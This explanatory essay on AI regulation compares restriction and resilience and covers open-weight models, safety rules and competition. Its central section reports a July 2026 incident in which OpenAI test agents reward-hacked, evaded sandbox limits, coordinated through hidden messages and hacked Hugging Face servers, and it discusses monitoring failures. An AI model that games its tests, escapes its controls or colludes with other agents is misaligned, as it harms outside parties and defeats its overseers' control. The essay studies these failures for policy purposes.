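Governments can defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. These defences work whether an attacker learned from an AI model, a textbook or a website. Governments can also defend against hacking by helping hospitals and schools find and repair weaknesses in their computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan note that, for years, anyone has been able to use programs that find software flaws much faster than people can. Attackers could use these programs too, but they became standard tools for defenders, who have better access to their own systems.

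Narayanan and Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and a government can easily afford to train one. They also argue that if everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that ran the same version of Windows. Limiting access leaves fewer outside researchers to find the flaws. And a restriction that depends on one barrier can fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

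MIRI's researchers reply that defence is not always possible. An attacker may need only one new germ, while a defender has to protect everyone. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

Resilience is the better answer to ordinary misuse, because it doesn't depend on keeping a secret. It would be much less useful against a system that could outthink the people defending against it. Narayanan and Kapoor call that danger "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also distrust estimates of the chance of disaster, such as the 10% that MIRI cites, because there are no similar past events to base them on. This is a fair criticism of the number, but the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is small.

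They acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate economic power, while making it widely available would do the reverse. They therefore recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as protection for whistleblowers, better reporting of accidents and more expertise in government.

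The other difficulty is political. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the American government is bad at organising this. A fair comparison would consider how governments are likely to enforce a ban and how they are likely to fund resilience, and neither option looks impressive on those terms.

Restriction and resilience can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Project Glasswing, which gave defenders Mythos first, is a restriction that supports resilience. Its value depends on how soon everyone else gets a similar model.

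### The dispute over open-weight models

A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The case for restricting open-weight models rests on these two facts and on the hacking ability of recent models.

The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the gap at about six months and suggests it has been stable for several years. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is a few months at most. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even sceptics rated it about equal to the best public models of early 2026. These estimates are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found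 for Chinese models.

The true gap may be somewhat larger, because companies keep their newest systems private for a while and developers can tune a model to do well on tests. If a ban stopped the leading companies from training better models but open-weight developers continued, the lead would disappear within months. But some of the progress in open models may depend on copying. The White House said it had information that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, using American chips in Thailand. If so, stopping the leading companies would also slow the companies that follow them.

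More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in 2026 in support of open-weight models. They argue that criminals will get such models anyway and that everyone else needs them for protection. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this position ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to be capable of dangerous hacking within a year.

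Stout argues that governments should police access to the leading companies' models instead. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company is better placed than a regulator to notice this. Stout's argument is sound for such copying, but policing access does little about misuse, because a criminal who runs a downloaded model has no account to close.

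Stout's legal and practical points are stronger. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, and the emergency law that presidents use for sanctions exempts informational materials. Chinese companies also make many of the best open models. An American ban could stop American releases and leave people with Chinese ones, much as the age-check laws led visitors to websites that ignored the rules.

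The Astral Codex Ten post recommends waiting for a warning, an unusual position for a writer who fears superintelligence. Hacking with open models would probably do billions of dollars of damage before it did anything worse, and governments would then restrict the models with public support. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most past attempts killed nobody, so the first attacks that AI made easier might also be small. The post acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so the first one to succeed might not be small. Waiting makes even less sense for superintelligence, because a system trying to take control would have good reason not to give any warning.

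### How AI compares with earlier restrictions

The bans on CFCs and on biological and nuclear weapons suggested six conditions that help a restriction work. A ban on training more advanced AI partly meets some of them and clearly fails one.

| Condition | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes | For most everyday uses |
| Few suppliers | Yes for the best chips, no for published models |
| Inputs that can be tracked | Yes for new chips, partly for old ones, no for ideas |
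| Violations that can be detected | Probably for large training runs, uncertain for small ones |
| Little demand from those who must comply | No |
| Agreement between rival states | Not yet |

Controlling chips is the most promising way to enforce a ban. Few companies could replace Nvidia or TSMC, so governments would have a small number of firms to regulate. In this respect advanced AI looks more like CFCs, which few companies made, than like illegal drugs, which have many producers. Existing models would also be adequate for most office work and programming, but they would be unlikely to satisfy a government that wanted a military advantage or a company that had promised its investors something better.

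The clearest obstacle to a ban on advanced AI is demand. DuPont could expect to profit from replacements for CFCs, and Nixon's advisers had little faith in biological weapons. AI companies, by contrast, have no replacement product to sell, and governments see AI as a source of wealth and power. Some of this demand might disappear if everyone stopped together. For example, Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has said he joined the race because it would go ahead without him. But neither the American nor the Chinese government has backed a ban.

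Whether inspectors could detect violations of a ban depends on how large a dangerous training run has to be. If it takes a vast data centre, inspectors could look for the facility, as they do with uranium enrichment. If better methods mean a few dozen chips are enough, violations would be harder to find, more like vials of germs.

A ban on advanced AI gets harder to enforce every year as companies sell more chips and researchers publish better methods. Political support for a ban may come only after a serious accident, when much of the equipment and knowledge has already spread. A government that acts sooner would find violations easier to detect, but it would have to impose the ban on companies and rival states that still want the technology.

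## Harms that AI systems cause where no ban is in force

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face. No law banned OpenAI from building or testing them, so a ban on AI can't have caused this harm.

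The comparison with drugs is weak here. Fentanyl has no effect until someone takes it, and that person usually bears much of the harm, but Hugging Face hadn't used the agents or agreed to the test. The formula for drug harm doesn't help much either, because OpenAI was the only user and there was only one disastrous series of tests.

Unlike drugs, AI agents can also respond to enforcement themselves. When police close a smuggling route, the traffickers look for another. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's security staff closed off ways that agents had been using to get around the limits on their test environment, but by 8 July agents had found new ones.

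This kind of harm is in one respect easier to police than drug dealing, because the victim has good reason to report it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

### What happened in July

The tests measured how well AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

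According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data. OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

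The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but a research paper about the test led them to expect that an automated grader would check their methods. Most agents joined the attack at least partly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check methods, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

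Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, arguing that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators also found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. This makes the attack less sinister, but it also means an agent can harm a stranger without having a hostile goal.

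The evidence has some weaknesses. The investigators analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour and how well the safeguards worked, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

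### Was it the technology or the regime?

The agents' conduct is the best evidence for blaming the technology. They were told to use only one particular weakness in each target program, yet hundreds of them attacked an unrelated company. OpenAI also says that all current frontier models sometimes "reward hack", meaning they earn a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. If so, the problem isn't limited to one badly made model.

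Those who blame the regime can point to OpenAI's own decisions, starting with how it trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks and rewards it for success, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded misconduct. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the experimental model.

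That explanation is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct.

The test also contributed, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing them would probably have kept most agents from looking for ways to cheat. But people will sometimes give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work too, so a better test might only have hidden the problem until later.

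OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents' tendency to attack computer systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. A hundredfold reduction in the attack on Hugging Face would still have left seven of the 700 agents attacking. One agent found both the login details and the first weakness that hundreds of others then used.

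The safeguards that block hacking would have hidden what the models could do, which was a reason to switch them off. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't use it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI worked on detecting this kind of behaviour after the attack.

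Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the tests, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop them.

The breach required both a capable model and weak controls, much as the overdose from an unlabelled pill required both the drug and the missing label. A model much worse at hacking would probably have stayed inside the test environment, even with the same poor monitoring. If OpenAI had watched the capable model closely and stopped the tests in June, the model would probably not have reached Hugging Face.

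Comparing a technology's effects under different rules is harder for AI than for drugs, because the rules can change how a model is trained. Fentanyl is the same molecule under every law, so we can compare its effects under a ban with those it would have in a clinic. An AI model's behaviour depends partly on what its developer rewarded, and different rules might have led OpenAI to train a different model. A critic of the rules can therefore blame them even for the agents' misconduct, as long as developers know how to train such behaviour out.

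OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as models improve and tasks become more complex. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It is uncertain whether methods like this will work on much more capable models. If they do, better rules could prevent most of the harm. If they don't, the danger will remain even in a well-run company, and containment will have to stop the harmful behaviour that training fails to remove.

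### When a weak safety rule backfires

OpenAI made most of these decisions for itself. A government could instead require a minimum level of safety, but a badly designed minimum can make products less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. The model has two companies, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

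The government first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer builds the system and decides how safe to make it. Finally, the specialist adapts the system and can make it safer. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, a safer product brings in more revenue, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 2:

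developer's profit = 2 × final safety − (developer's safety work)²

specialist's profit = 2 × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without any rule, each company contributes 1 unit, because contributing more would reduce its profit. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now suppose the government requires a safety level of 1.6, below the product's current level of 2, and applies the requirement only to the specialist. The developer can then do no safety work, knowing that the law will force the specialist to reach 1.6. This saves the developer 1 in costs and loses it only 0.8 in revenue, so the rule lowers safety from 2 to 1.6.

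| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.4 for the specialist | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, a minimum below 1.5 for the specialist changes nothing, and one between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A minimum of 2.4 raises safety, but the developer leaves the specialist to do nearly all the work for no profit. Setting a minimum for both companies gives the same safety as the 2.4 minimum and makes both better off than with no rule. Each would gain from doing more if it could be sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

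Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule on specialists can backfire in a wide range of cases if, without the rule, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. In their example, which has three specialists and also counts performance, such a rule lowers safety in two of the three fields. They haven't shown that any real law has had this effect.

The example assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. They may when they are the ones in danger, but Hugging Face wasn't a customer for the tests that harmed it. If buyers don't care about harm to strangers, companies will do too little to prevent it even without a badly designed rule. A law that covered only specialists also would not have applied to the July attack, because the developer was testing its own model without one.

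### Competition between companies and countries

The mathematical model includes only one developer, so it leaves out competition. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Both might prefer that every company test for longer, but neither can bring that about alone. American states faced a similar problem with sports betting.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list racing between companies and the spread of dangerous capabilities among the main drawbacks of light regulation, which they call "extremely unsafe". They also think a national project in which the American government raced to build advanced AI would carry a high risk of losing control of it. If they are right, replacing competition between companies with competition between governments wouldn't solve the problem. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, the group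 behind the proposed treaty to halt advanced AI. Their ratings are judgments, and they haven't measured how much danger competition adds.

The usual argument for weak rules is that a country with strict ones will fall behind. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America could lose the race with China without it. The freeze never became law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters.

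Abiri argues that a country that gave up safety rules would gain only a brief advantage rather than the promised lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Estimates put later gaps at roughly half a year, which also suggests that leads are short.

But a short lead can support the opposite conclusion, because a country that slows down alone could soon lose that lead. Abiri's point is strongest when both countries can agree to keep their rules, or when the rules barely slow anyone down.

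He argues that good rules often don't slow companies down, since clear requirements reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This overstates the role of the standards, because cheaper batteries and government subsidies also mattered a great deal. Emissions rules also rewarded companies for building a different product, whereas a rule requiring longer testing of the same AI model may only add to its cost.

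Abiri also disputes that moving faster will make a country more secure. He expects weak rules to give hostile governments better tools for propaganda and hacking, and later to put biological weapons within reach of many more people. In the longer run, he thinks countries racing to build AI that matches human abilities might deploy systems they can't control. The July attack gives this last worry some support, because it showed that a leading company could lose control of its agents for days, but it doesn't show that foreign competition was the reason.

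Nobody has established that commercial competition was the reason either. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its research system. It may have been in a hurry, or it may not have understood the problem. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost. So competition didn't prevent it from slowing down, at least once the damage was public.

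A change in Anthropic's policy shows the effect of competition more directly. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The risk of leaving the field to less careful companies is a reasonable argument for the change, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause first.

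### The rules at the end of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might well have asked why OpenAI wasn't monitoring its most dangerous tests. But the accord is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it could suffer embarrassment but no legal penalty.

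Some American states have binding rules. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The July attack might not count as a serious incident, because the law's definition covers loss of control of a model only when it causes death or injury. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

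The European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they could exclude an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

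For now, the delay puts more of Europe's new duties on developers than on specialists. In the example by Laufer and colleagues, regulating the developer alone made products slightly safer, so the delay may do less harm than regulating specialists first would have done. The gap for experimental models is more worrying. Much AI regulation, like much regulation of medicines, concentrates on what reaches the public, but an AI agent in a laboratory can harm people outside it before anyone releases the model.

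Ordinary hacking laws don't easily fill this gap, because they mostly punish people who knowingly break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. A victim could sue for negligence but would have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts have long made the owners of tigers and other wild animals pay for the harm the animals do, even if the owners took care. A similar rule for AI agents would give developers a reason to prevent harm to strangers without specifying how. It would work less well for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

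OpenAI's own rules changed the most after July. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to software tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to pause the tests two weeks before the breach. But a company can weaken its own rules just as easily, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its pledge.

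### Mistakes that can't be undone

Oregon reversed its decriminalisation of drug possession after about three and a half years. The reversal could not undo any deaths the policy had caused, but voters and legislators could see the results and change course. Most arguments about drug laws assume that a state can try a rule, compare itself with its neighbours and repeal the rule if it fails.

People who fear superintelligence say this method doesn't work for the danger that concerns them most. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would probably lead to human extinction, which would leave nobody to repeal the rules that allowed it. On this view, an unnecessary ban is a much smaller mistake, because governments can lift it and get most of the benefits later.

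The chance to learn before making an irreversible choice can justify delay even when the risk is small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new AI system does 100 units of good if it is safe and 10,000 units of harm if it isn't. Building it at once is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. Suppose also that waiting a year would do 5 units of harm but reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. Waiting would then be better than building at once if the chance of disaster was above 0.05%.

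Sceptics reply that this argument assumes the risk in dispute. Irreversibility makes a catastrophe worse but no more likely. People can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology, but in the example, someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million should build at once. Kapoor and Narayanan would not accept either figure as reliable. The value of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If researchers can discover how such systems behave only by building them, a year's delay may lose 5 units and leave everyone just as uncertain.

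A ban can have permanent effects too, such as the deaths of people waiting for cures, or enforcement powers that a government refuses to give up. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful political arrangements becoming permanent as moderate under a global halt, the same as under light regulation. They still favour the halt because they think it would make loss of control, war and misuse less likely. So, as the sceptics say, their preference depends on how likely they think those disasters are.

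Both sides can cite the July attack. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. A sceptic can answer that the damage was limited, that Hugging Face shut the agents out and that OpenAI withdrew the experimental model. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, so their report can't show which side is right.

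Without an agreed estimate of the risk of extinction, developers can still base some decisions on whether a step is reversible. OpenAI could lock away the experimental model because it had never published the trained parameters. Testing a model thoroughly before publishing it delays the release, but the developer can still change its mind in the meantime.
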